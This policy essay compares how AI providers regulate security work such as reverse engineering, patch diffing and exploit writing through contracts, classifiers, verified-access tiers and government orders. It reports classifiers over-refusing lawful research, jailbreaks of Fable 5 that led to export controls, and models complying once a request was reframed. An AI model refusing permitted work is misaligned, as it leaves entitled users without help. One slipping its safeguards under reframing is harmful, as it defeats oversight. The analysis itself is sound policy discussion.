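Faster exploits make it more useful for defenders to understand a patch on the day it comes out. When attackers needed a month to write an exploit, a company that installed updates within two weeks was usually safe without knowing what the updates fixed. In Anthropic's Windows tests, working exploits took less than a day. A company that updated 900 of its 1,000 computers at an even pace over a week would still have about 870 vulnerable after the first day.

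The company then has to decide which updates to rush and which services to switch off in the meantime. The same tests showed that the vendor's notice may not be a reliable guide. An analyst who compares the two versions of the program can check how dangerous the flaw is and write a rule that detects attempts to exploit it. This helps most where updates are slow, as in hospitals and factories, and least where computers update themselves overnight.

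Vendors can meet some of this need by sharing details privately. Microsoft has long given selected security companies advance information about its patches so that they can prepare detection rules. Such schemes leave out any defender the vendor hasn't selected, and the details can leak. In 2025, Microsoft cut back the information it gave some Chinese companies after attacks on its SharePoint software raised suspicions of a leak.

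Publishing the full analysis on the first day is harder to justify than doing the analysis. Capable attackers can produce their own exploit cheaply, but anyone can use a published one for free and without skill. Waiting a week or two to publish still protects customers from less capable attackers, though no longer from all attackers.

The law doesn't distinguish well between analysing and publishing. In the United States, fair use probably covers comparing two versions of a program, but a licence can forbid the comparison. In the EU, the right to decompile a program to correct an error becomes harder to invoke once the vendor has released a fix, because customers can usually correct the error by installing the fix. A security company that decompiles the patch to protect other people's computers has an even weaker argument, although its work is more valuable now that attackers need only hours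 to turn a patch into an exploit.

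## What do AI providers allow, block and reserve for verified users?

An AI system may refuse to help a researcher decompile her router's firmware even when the law allows her to do it. AI providers control security work through usage policies, classifier safeguards and verified access. A usage policy is the part of the contract that sets out what customers may do. A classifier safeguard is a separate AI system that blocks requests or answers it rates as too risky. Verified access loosens the blocking for customers whose identity and work the provider has checked.

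These controls sometimes give different results. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a blocked request doesn't by itself mean that the user broke the rules. Anthropic also monitors use and can suspend an account later, so an answer from the model doesn't mean the request was allowed.

### What the contracts permit

Anthropic's policy bans using its products to discover or exploit vulnerabilities "without authorization of the system owner". It allows research on systems the user owns or operates, research the owner has authorised, and research within the scope of a bug bounty or disclosure policy, provided the activity complies with applicable law.

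The researcher owns her router, so the exception should cover her when she tests it. Whether it covers her when she tests a program on her laptop is less clear. The ban applies to "systems, networks, or applications", and a vendor usually keeps ownership of an application and only licenses copies. If the "system owner" is whoever owns the application, she needs the vendor's permission to look for flaws in almost any commercial program. The more natural reading is that she is the system owner because she operates the laptop and everything on it, but the policy doesn't define the term.

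The condition about applicable law makes the policy's exception depend on each country's copyright rules. Australian researchers can rely on their country's statutory exception for security testing, but it is unclear whether copyright law allows a German researcher to search for unknown flaws, so it is also unclear whether the policy does. The American exemption for security research dropped a similar condition in 2021.

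The policy also forbids infringing other people's intellectual property, which adds little, because copying that qualifies as fair use doesn't infringe. Another clause bans behaviour that circumvents "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". Read literally, that could include decompiling a program in breach of its licence, but the clause appears among rules on scams and phishing, so Anthropic probably didn't intend it to cover decompiling.

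Anthropic holds users responsible for what their agents do through connected tools. If a researcher's agent finds a password in the firmware and logs in to the manufacturer's server, she is responsible to Anthropic for the login even if a court would find that she never intended the access. The penalty is the loss of her account. The manufacturer has no obvious way to enforce the contract because it isn't a party to it.

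OpenAI's wording is slightly more lenient towards people who work offline. The Cyber Abuse Policy that verified users must accept defines abuse as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system, including through dual-use work without proper authorisation. Reading a binary on a disconnected laptop does not compromise anyone's system. But OpenAI restricts its verified-access programme to systems, applications and data that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test or analyse, so it again matters who owns an application.

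The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy has no specific rule on finding vulnerabilities. It forbids violating intellectual property rights and compromising the security of other people's services, for example by generating malware. Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific work, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. The policy leaves room for binary analysis but gives researchers little certainty about the limits.

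### What the classifiers block

A classifier can't check who owns a router, so it has to judge the risk mainly from the kind of task. Anthropic published the categories it uses for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing or improving malware, evading security products, denial-of-service attacks | Block everything |
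| High-risk dual use | Bug bounties, penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Malware reverse engineering, debugging, fixing known flaws, questions about historical vulnerabilities | Allow, with occasional mistaken blocks |
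| Outside these classifiers | Game modding and cheating, web scraping | Leave to other classifiers, or allow |

A bug bounty hunter who follows every rule of a vendor's programme complies with Anthropic's usage policy, but Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block the work anyway. Anthropic explains that legitimate and criminal hacking can look identical, and can be told apart only by the person's identity and authorisation.

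Game modding, by contrast, can carry serious legal risk, as the volunteers who built a substitute for Blizzard's Battle.net found out, but the cybersecurity classifiers don't cover it. They assess the danger of an attack, not violations of a game company's copyright or licence terms. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some activities outside this list and that it considers others harmless, but it doesn't specify which applies to modding.

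Decompiling an ordinary commercial program doesn't appear in any category. Asking a model to explain a function resembles debugging, so it would probably count as benign. Asking it to find a vulnerability in that function could be low-risk or high-risk, depending on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. The researcher can't know this before she finds the flaw. The boundary between low-risk and high-risk requests also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

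Anthropic accepts that attackers can use a vendor's patch to build exploits for known vulnerabilities (N-days), and gives this as a reason to block automatic exploit generation. An analyst comparing two versions of a Windows driver may therefore get help understanding what changed, but not a working exploit to show how dangerous the flaw is.

The upper categories still seem to apply to Fable 5.2, the current version. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2's classifiers block penetration testing and exploit generation. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a new list, so the examples in the old one may not all still apply. The Fable 5 list classifies malware reverse engineering as benign, for instance, but Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page from October, warned users of its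 general models that the safeguards might interrupt malware analysis.

The same page lists what anyone may do without verification, including reviewing code, patching known issues and finding vulnerabilities "in your own source code". An outsider who has only the binary is therefore more likely to need verification than the vendor, which has the source code.

When Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says users could turn off this automatic switching in earlier versions of Fable. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so it may also refuse. If it answers, a researcher who doesn't notice the switch could mistake the older model's failure to find a flaw for evidence that the firmware is safe.

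### Anthropic's three tiers

Fable has a twin called Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with strong safeguards on Fable so that the company can offer it to everyone. Verified users can get Mythos. Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers, all of which include it:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
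|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Organisations, for up to 25 users |
| What it permits | Malware analysis, incident response, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
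| What Anthropic asks for | Proof of identity, a description of the work, basic account security | Evidence of a working test team, background checks, company-controlled devices | The same controls and more, authority to test such systems, and an account of what Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Time to a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | No target; Anthropic consults the US government |

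An individual needs a paid subscription and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. These are modest requirements for access to one of the strongest models available. Anthropic intends this access for bug bounty hunters, among others.

Red Team Access requires much more, and meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval. A testing firm can qualify by showing a recognised accreditation or a recent CVE credit in its own name. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. A company's internal team must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

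The division between the tiers limits what a lone bug hunter can do with AI. Defense Access covers "vulnerability triage and validation", which should let her confirm that malformed input crashes a program. Turning the crash into an exploit that takes control of the device is exploit development, which falls under Red Team Access, a tier closed to individuals. Vendors often pay more for a report that includes a working exploit, so a hunter at a large firm has an advantage unrelated to skill.

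No tier lists reverse engineering of commercial software. The closest category is "internal use", which includes independent bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure within the programme's rules. A consultancy that analyses products for clients needs separate approval. If its own staff run the model, clients may receive only finished reports that the staff have reviewed.

Some applicants may be turned down for reasons unrelated to their competence. Anthropic is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, a group that probably includes companies that sell phone-unlocking tools. It also considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over its access. This would presumably count against a company in China, because the state has so much influence over security research there.

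Every tier excludes denial-of-service attacks, extortion, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Members must generally let Anthropic retain their data so it can watch for misuse. Retention makes Anthropic more likely to catch a criminal who passed the identity check, but it makes uploading a vendor's firmware legally riskier. In the EU, for example, it weakens the argument that the provider only carries out the researcher's instructions.

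Anthropic also offers Mythos through Claude Security, which scans a business customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers never prompt the model themselves, so they can't ask it for an exploit. Because the product scans code that the customer owns, it again helps vendors more than people studying somebody else's binary.

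### OpenAI's changing treatment of reverse engineering

OpenAI has been more explicit than Anthropic about binaries, but not consistent. In April 2026, it listed binary reverse engineering as a capability of GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for vetted defenders. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) listed it among the tasks that the ordinary GPT-5.5 model would refuse less often for verified users. By June, OpenAI's help page *Trusted Access for Cyber* had grouped reverse engineering and malware analysis with "higher risk workflows" such as exploit development, for which it recommended the more specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber.

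In May, OpenAI demonstrated the access levels by asking for an exploit for a published flaw in a popular web framework. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server to run it on, but refused to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber also prepared the live attack. The difference between the middle and top levels is close to the distinction computer-crime law makes between a copy tested on your own machine and a system someone else runs.

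In August, OpenAI replaced this arrangement with two tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue covers defensive work such as code review, malware analysis and checking patches. Red covers authorised vulnerability research, exploit testing and attack simulations, and includes access to specialised models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often different models answered a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together:

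| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue made almost no difference on this test, even though it removed the system-level safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining refusals came from the model itself, which OpenAI had trained to decline such requests. A provider that wants to help penetration testers therefore has to switch off the classifier and train a more permissive model.

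The figures are less informative about ordinary reverse engineering because OpenAI wrote the requests and chose them from the riskiest security work. A low score doesn't mean that Blue users can't get help reading a binary. The test also measured whether a model complied, not whether its answers were correct.

For newer models, the rules depend on the version. According to OpenAI's current help page:

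| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

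Individuals can now apply only for Blue, though in August OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals. A few may still have Red as an exception. A verified freelancer therefore faces the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model, as someone who never applied. At Anthropic, the same freelancer could use Mythos 5.2 with reduced safeguards for defensive work. OpenAI's current page no longer mentions binary reverse engineering, so she can't tell whether the permission announced in May still applies after the reorganisation.

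Approval also applies only to requests made with Daybreak turned on. OpenAI forbids approved users from sharing their access with customers, and directs companies that want to build products for outside users to a separate partner programme.

### Complaints about false blocks

When Fable 5 came out in June, security researchers complained that it refused harmless work. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, saying it rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". A French report, *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, describes similar complaints that simple code analysis triggered the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading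 models, not just Anthropic's.

Anthropic had admitted at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. It later said it had deliberately given Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

Safety classifiers annoy many people because they can block more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 security requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks 5% of the other 9,900 would block 590 requests, 495 (84%) of them legitimate. Making the classifier stricter to catch two or three more harmful requests could easily block hundreds more legitimate ones.

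Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that its safeguards are just as robust. The same example shows how these claims can both be true. A 60% fall would leave 236 blocks, enough to stop the same 95 harmful requests while wrongly blocking only 141 legitimate ones. But a count of blocks doesn't show which requests Anthropic stopped blocking, and the company hasn't published the share of legitimate requests that the classifiers still block.

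OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards could block legitimate defensive work. It presented GPT-5.6-Cyber partly as a response to GPT-5.5-Cyber repeatedly refusing requests from researchers OpenAI had already approved.

Both companies' main remedy is verification, but it doesn't end the blocking. In a July help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, Anthropic said it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to keep blocking some legitimate work by approved users. It offered a form for reporting such errors. Applicants rejected under the current programme can reapply after seven days.

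The public complaints are individual accounts, mostly from people with large audiences, so they can't show how often the classifiers make mistakes. But they are consistent with what the providers say. In October, Anthropic still described its general models' safeguards as conservative enough to "block most cyber work" in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and said it was trying to reduce mistaken blocks on secure coding.

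### Open-weight models

When someone runs an open-weight model on her own computer, no provider monitors her requests. A company that hosts the model for others can add a classifier to screen requests, but someone who has the weights can run the model without one. The remaining limits are the licence and any safeguards the developer trained into the model.

Many AI model licences contain no terms about security work. DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7, which BinaryAudit tested on finding hidden backdoors, use the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the models as long as they keep the copyright notice. The licence for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, adds only a requirement that very large commercial products display the model's name.

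Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama 4 models is stricter. It forbids creating malware, interfering with computer systems and infringing other people's rights. A researcher who examines a binary on her own computer breaks none of these rules if her copying is lawful. A criminal breaks several, but Meta can't enforce them unless it finds out what he is doing on his own machine.

Moonshot tried to limit misuse through training instead. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous model's 33%. Most of the improvement over that model probably comes from general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without making the model worse at other tasks. Somebody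 with enough computing power could also download the model and train it on the missing material.

One advantage of this approach over a classifier is that users can't switch it off. But it affects everyone equally. A hospital's security team gets the same weakened model as a criminal and has no verification programme to apply to.

Closed providers' restrictions are less effective when open-weight models are close behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published on 16 October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months. If that gap applied to the results Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview in April, an open-weight model would match them in October or November. The gap may be wider for compiled code. In BinaryAudit's early 2026 results, the best open-weight models located about half as many backdoors as the best closed ones.

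### Reverse engineering the AI products themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google restrict reverse engineering of their own services, although their models can decompile other people's software. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid decompiling, disassembling or reverse engineering its services, and OpenAI's terms include a similar ban that also covers its models and algorithms. Google forbids reverse engineering its services or machine learning models to extract trade secrets. All three make an exception where the law doesn't allow such a restriction, as with outside testing in the EU.

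Customers can't decompile a cloud model, because its weights stay on the provider's servers, so bans on decompiling matter more for programs that customers install. In April 2025, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had sent a takedown notice to a developer who had deobfuscated its coding agent, Claude Code, and posted the resulting source code on GitHub. The complaint relied on copyright, and publishing a whole reconstructed program is hard to defend as fair use, whoever made it.

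Studying a provider's program for security flaws is easier to defend, and Anthropic's usage policy permits it within the scope of a disclosure programme. The policy also forbids using the models' outputs to train another AI model without permission. This goes further than most software licences because it limits what customers may do with the answers they paid for, not only whether competitors may reverse engineer the product.

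## Should providers' rules match the law, go further or depart from it?

An AI provider has three broad options for security work, and Anthropic's current rules mix all three. It can match the law by helping whenever the user may lawfully do the work and refusing otherwise. It can go further than the law by refusing everything unlawful and some lawful work. Or it can depart from the law and decide based on how much harm its help would add, which means refusing some lawful requests and helping with some unlawful ones.

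### Matching the law

Legislators have already weighed vendors' interests against researchers'. Australia's parliament, for instance, decided that the owner of a copy of a program may decompile it to test its security, and that no licence can take this right away. An AI provider that refuses to help doesn't break that law, because researchers can still use a decompiler such as Ghidra. But the right is less useful if attackers have AI and researchers don't, and researchers have no vote on the provider's rules.

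The law is also fairly predictable, since statutes are public and courts explain their rulings. Verified users of AI models complain that the same request can get a full answer one day, a shortened one the next and a refusal after that, according to a July 2026 report by the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* proposes that AI agents refuse to take illegal actions for their users, which is half of what matching the law would involve. It concedes that the law imposes duties on persons, so an AI agent has none to follow. A provider could avoid that problem by asking whether the *user* may legally do the work. Matching the law would also commit the provider to helping whenever the work is lawful, which the paper doesn't propose and no reverse engineering law requires.

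A provider that wants to match the law may struggle to decide which country's law to match. Suppose a researcher in London asks an American provider's model to decompile firmware made by a German company. British law probably forbids it, American law probably allows it, and German law is unclear. If the provider follows the strictest law, it will apply British restrictions to American researchers too. If it follows the law where each user lives, it has to find out where they live and settle questions that no court has answered.

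The provider also can't see who bought the router or why she wants to study it, so a rule that depends on what users say about themselves favours people who lie well. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that three leading models all refused one request and complied with another that asked for identical actions but had a different introduction.

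Supporters can reply that sellers of ordinary tools aren't expected to solve this problem either. The NSA gives Ghidra away without asking what people own. A provider could put the legal test in its contract, have users confirm that they meet it, and leave the courts to deal with those who lie. This is a good answer for reading a binary, which rarely causes immediate harm, but not for writing an exploit, because a court can't undo the attack.

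### Going further than the law

Criminal law mostly punishes people after the crime, and only if the police can find and arrest them. One model can help thousands of attackers at once, including those in countries that won't extradite them. A provider can refuse a request before anyone gets hurt, without having to prove intent. Linder and colleagues add that a small fraction of cyberattacks cause a disproportionate share of the damage. If so, blocking a few dangerous kinds of request could prevent a lot of harm without restricting most security work.

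The blocks also affect people who have every right to do the work. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes a product engineer who asked Claude Code to look for simple security problems in his own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it. He could have applied for verified access, but objected to the wait, the identity check and the data retention. This is a single angry blog post, but the complaint is reasonable, since reverse engineering law doesn't stop people from repairing their own code.

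Researchers can also avoid a provider's rules by using other models. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of the exploit trader Crowdfense, told InternetUA that his colleagues use leading cloud models mainly for reverse engineering, and use models on their own machines to find and exploit flaws. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, said refusals were pushing law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models. Both men would benefit from looser rules. Crowdfense also has another reason to work locally, because an unreported flaw can be worth millions and the company wants to keep it secret.

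*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that access controls fail once capable open-weight models are widely available. But controls on the best closed models can delay attackers until open-weight models catch up, which takes six or seven months by Epoch AI's estimate. That delay helps if vendors fix flaws and customers install the fixes in that time, but it does much less to protect a hospital scanner that won't get an update for years.

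### Judging by added harm

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, have published a detailed version of the third option. They would judge a request by its technical content and ignore the user's stated purpose. They would weigh how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much damage that attack could do and how much expertise the answer contains. They would also weigh how much the answer would help defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests. A model that scans a private codebase for common flaws contributes little to an attack. It contributes more if it writes exploits for those flaws, and nearly everything if it finds targets online and attacks them.

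The expected harm a model adds is the damage an attack would do multiplied by how much the model raises the chance of success. Suppose an attack would cost its victim $1 million. If the model raises the attacker's chance from 70% to 75%, it adds $50,000 of expected harm, while raising it from 5% to 55% adds $500,000. The provider would then compare that figure with the benefit to everyone who makes the same request honestly.

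Nobody can measure these numbers well. Linder and colleagues' experts sometimes disagreed about how much skill a task required. Attackers can also split an attack into harmless-looking requests, which the framework can't detect by itself.

Anthropic already makes this comparison when it grades jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Under its draft scale, a jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would rate zero for added capability today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

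If added danger is the test, copyright hardly matters. Someone who cracks a game may cost the publisher a sale but doesn't put a hospital at risk, and the publisher can sue. The provider could still be liable in some circumstances, even after *Cox*. If it announced that it ignores copyright, that would be useful evidence for anyone trying to show that it encouraged infringement.

There is also the democratic objection that Congress chose to protect software locks, so a company that helps people break them is overruling it. In an April essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie argued that a model as powerful as Mythos should not be governed "solely by the internal judgment of its creators". They were writing about who got access to Mythos Preview, but their objection is stronger when a company's judgement replaces a statute.

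A provider can largely answer both objections by banning infringement in its contract without using its security classifiers to detect it. The user remains responsible for obeying the law, and the copyright owner can still enforce it. The provider decides only which violations it will itself try to prevent.

### Four test cases

The table sets the law beside current provider rules, mainly Anthropic's, because it has published the most detailed list.

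| Case | The law | Current provider rules | Where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing malware | Rarely a problem in practice | Meant to be allowed, but classifiers may interrupt it | Classifiers sometimes stop lawful work |
| Studying a lawfully bought router whose maker forbids research | Usually allowed by US copyright law, but may breach the licence; allowed in Australia; unclear in the EU; decompiling is probably unlawful in Britain | Allowed on systems the user owns or operates, if the law permits it; classifiers may block the search for flaws | Lawful research may need verification |
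| Patch diffing | Probably fair use in the US, though a licence may forbid it; harder to justify in the EU | Explaining a change is probably allowed; writing an exploit requires special access | European law restricts the reading, while providers restrict the exploit |
| Removing a game's copy protection | Usually unlawful | Contracts ban infringement, but Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover modding or cheating | The law is stricter than the classifiers |

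Malware analysis should be an easy case, because all three options support allowing it. Copyright protects malicious code too, and an analyst who captures a sample has no licence, which the European exceptions for lawful users seem to require. But a criminal who sued her would have to admit to writing the code. AppSec Santa (2026) reports, however, that Claude Code refused to explain the installation script of a worm that searched computers for Claude Code's own login tokens. The refusal came before Anthropic published its list of benign uses, and the author reconstructed the request from memory. If the account is accurate, the rule was fine and the classifier misapplied it.

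In the router case, a provider that matched the law would reach a different answer in each country. The maker's ban shouldn't matter much under any of the options, because breaking a licence term isn't normally a crime, a ban on research doesn't make the research dangerous, and the maker can enforce its own contract. A provider that enforced the ban would give the maker more control than the courts in some countries would.

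Patch diffing is the strongest case for going further than the law. If a provider followed only US copyright law, it might help almost anyone turn a new Windows update into an exploit within hours, while most customers were still unprotected. But refusing to help also hinders defenders. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told InternetUA that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. Verified access is a reasonable compromise if defenders can get it quickly.

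The game is the only case in which the law is clearly stricter than the classifiers. Section 1201 generally forbids breaking the lock, with narrow exemptions, such as one for games whose authentication servers have shut down. European law also protects game locks strongly. A provider that matched the law would usually refuse, while one that considered only added danger would usually help. But a classifier that blocked every request to break a lock would also block the researcher who decrypts her router's firmware under the US exemption, because the technique can be the same. It would do less damage if it blocked only requests plainly about playing a game without paying.

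Copyright law is therefore a reasonable guide to who may read a program, at least in countries with an exception for security research. But legislators designed it to protect authors, so it is little help in deciding when writing an exploit becomes too dangerous.

### Is a router you bought a "system you own"?

Anthropic's usage policy doesn't settle whether a device counts as a researcher's own system when the vendor only licenses its software. If a router she bought doesn't count, the policy's other ways to get permission depend on the manufacturer, which could then veto her research.

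Copyright exceptions don't require full ownership. The US exemption requires a lawfully acquired device, Australia's exception covers the owner or licensee of a copy, and EU law generally requires a right to use the program. The policy's phrase "own or operate" should have a similar meaning.

Anthropic could remove the doubt by covering any lawfully obtained copy of a program that runs on equipment the user controls, whatever the licence says about research. This would include her router and her laptop's firmware, but not the manufacturer's update server, where a mistake could affect other customers.

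### Excluding individuals from the higher tiers

Individuals can't apply for Anthropic's two upper tiers or, normally, for OpenAI's Daybreak Red. Most reverse engineering laws don't distinguish between individuals and organisations. The US security research exemption and Belgium's safe harbour are open to anyone who meets their conditions. Under section 1201(g), an encryption researcher's training and employment matter, but only as one factor among several.

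Governments sometimes favour organisations over individuals, but not usually for examining a product one has bought. The nearest parallel is the American programme for hacking foreign criminals, which admits only vetted companies. But those companies break into other people's computers, while a bug hunter may work only on her own. Another US exemption, which lets researchers break digital locks on books and films to analyse them by computer, is limited to people working with nonprofit institutions.

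Providers have practical reasons to treat companies and individuals differently. A company can check its employees' backgrounds, manage their computers and cut off one person's access. Even so, Anthropic treats evidence inconsistently. A testing firm can support its application for Red Team Access with a single recent CVE credit in its own name, while an individual with ten credits can't apply.

OpenAI's stated principles conflict on this point. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin as saying in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) said that defenders should get broad access, but that access should "scale with trust". Any system that grades users by trust will pick some winners. The rules are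 easier to defend if a lone researcher can earn that trust.

### The export control order of June 2026

Sometimes a government order, rather than a general law on security research or a provider's ordinary policy, determines who can use a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off both models for foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the order covered Anthropic's own staff who weren't US citizens. The order took effect at once and Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

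The government acted after learning that researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic says the workaround exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

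For almost three weeks, a researcher in Texas or Berlin couldn't use Fable 5 on a router she had bought, although copyright and computer-crime law hadn't changed. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and says AI companies may need ways to determine their users' nationality. A provider whose rules matched the law would also have had to obey the order, which weakens the argument that following the law makes access predictable.

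The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic made security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. It also trained a stricter classifier, which it admitted would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The settlement therefore also burdened ordinary users, who had no say in it.

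Government defenders had trouble with access that month too. Defense One (2026) describes an account, attributed to an official, that the NSA's test teams had lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Anthropic's partner programme. On 25 June, Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Axios's source described a request, not an order, so OpenAI could presumably have refused, though refusing might have harmed its relations with the government.

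Anthropic responded by calling for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers, with a durable and transparent process for government involvement in releases. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a policy paper on export controls for AI, similarly recommends that governments publish their criteria and procedures, define in law which uses need state oversight, and keep access open for defenders in allied countries during a restriction. With published criteria, researchers would have known what the June order covered and what Anthropic had to do to end it, although the criteria would not have prevented the order.

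### The December statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had told the US government and consulted it about what to publish and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and exact timelines.

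The two companies are also adding safeguards so that their models won't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards could affect independent researchers. Section 1201(g) has an exception for encryption research, and Anthropic listed testing common encryption protocols as low-risk for Fable 5. The statement doesn't define the new limits, so a researcher can't tell whether a model will still help her check her router's encryption.

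There is a good case for secrecy here. A vendor can usually fix an ordinary flaw with an update, but no single vendor can fix a weakness in the mathematics, so everyone who relies on the affected method has to replace it. The companies expect to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. Publishing an attack before then could leave many organisations with no defence.

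But outsiders can't check whether the companies have judged the danger correctly. The US government's warnings on 2 December were hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three federal bodies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA separately called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The companies' statement mentions telling only the US government, although people everywhere use the same cryptography.

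The companies also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They use it to defend their own testing, but it applies equally to customers whose cryptographic research the new safeguards may block. The difference is that a company can restrict access to its own researchers' findings but can't control what a customer does with an answer.

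The government may have had more influence than the statement suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, though it is unclear whether all of them paused it. VandeHei says the administration has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He approves of the cooperation, and it may well have been wise, but a researcher who loses access this way can't find or challenge the rule that applied to her.

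### What providers and legislators could change

A provider could start by presuming that research is permitted wherever a statutory exemption applies. In the United States, a researcher would confirm that she bought the router, works in a safe setting and wants to improve security. The usage policy would then treat her analysis as authorised, even if the maker objects. The provider would give up little, since its classifiers could still block exploit writing. This approach would do less for researchers in Britain, which has no suitable exemption. The researcher's declarations also shouldn't switch off any safeguards, because a criminal can make the same ones.

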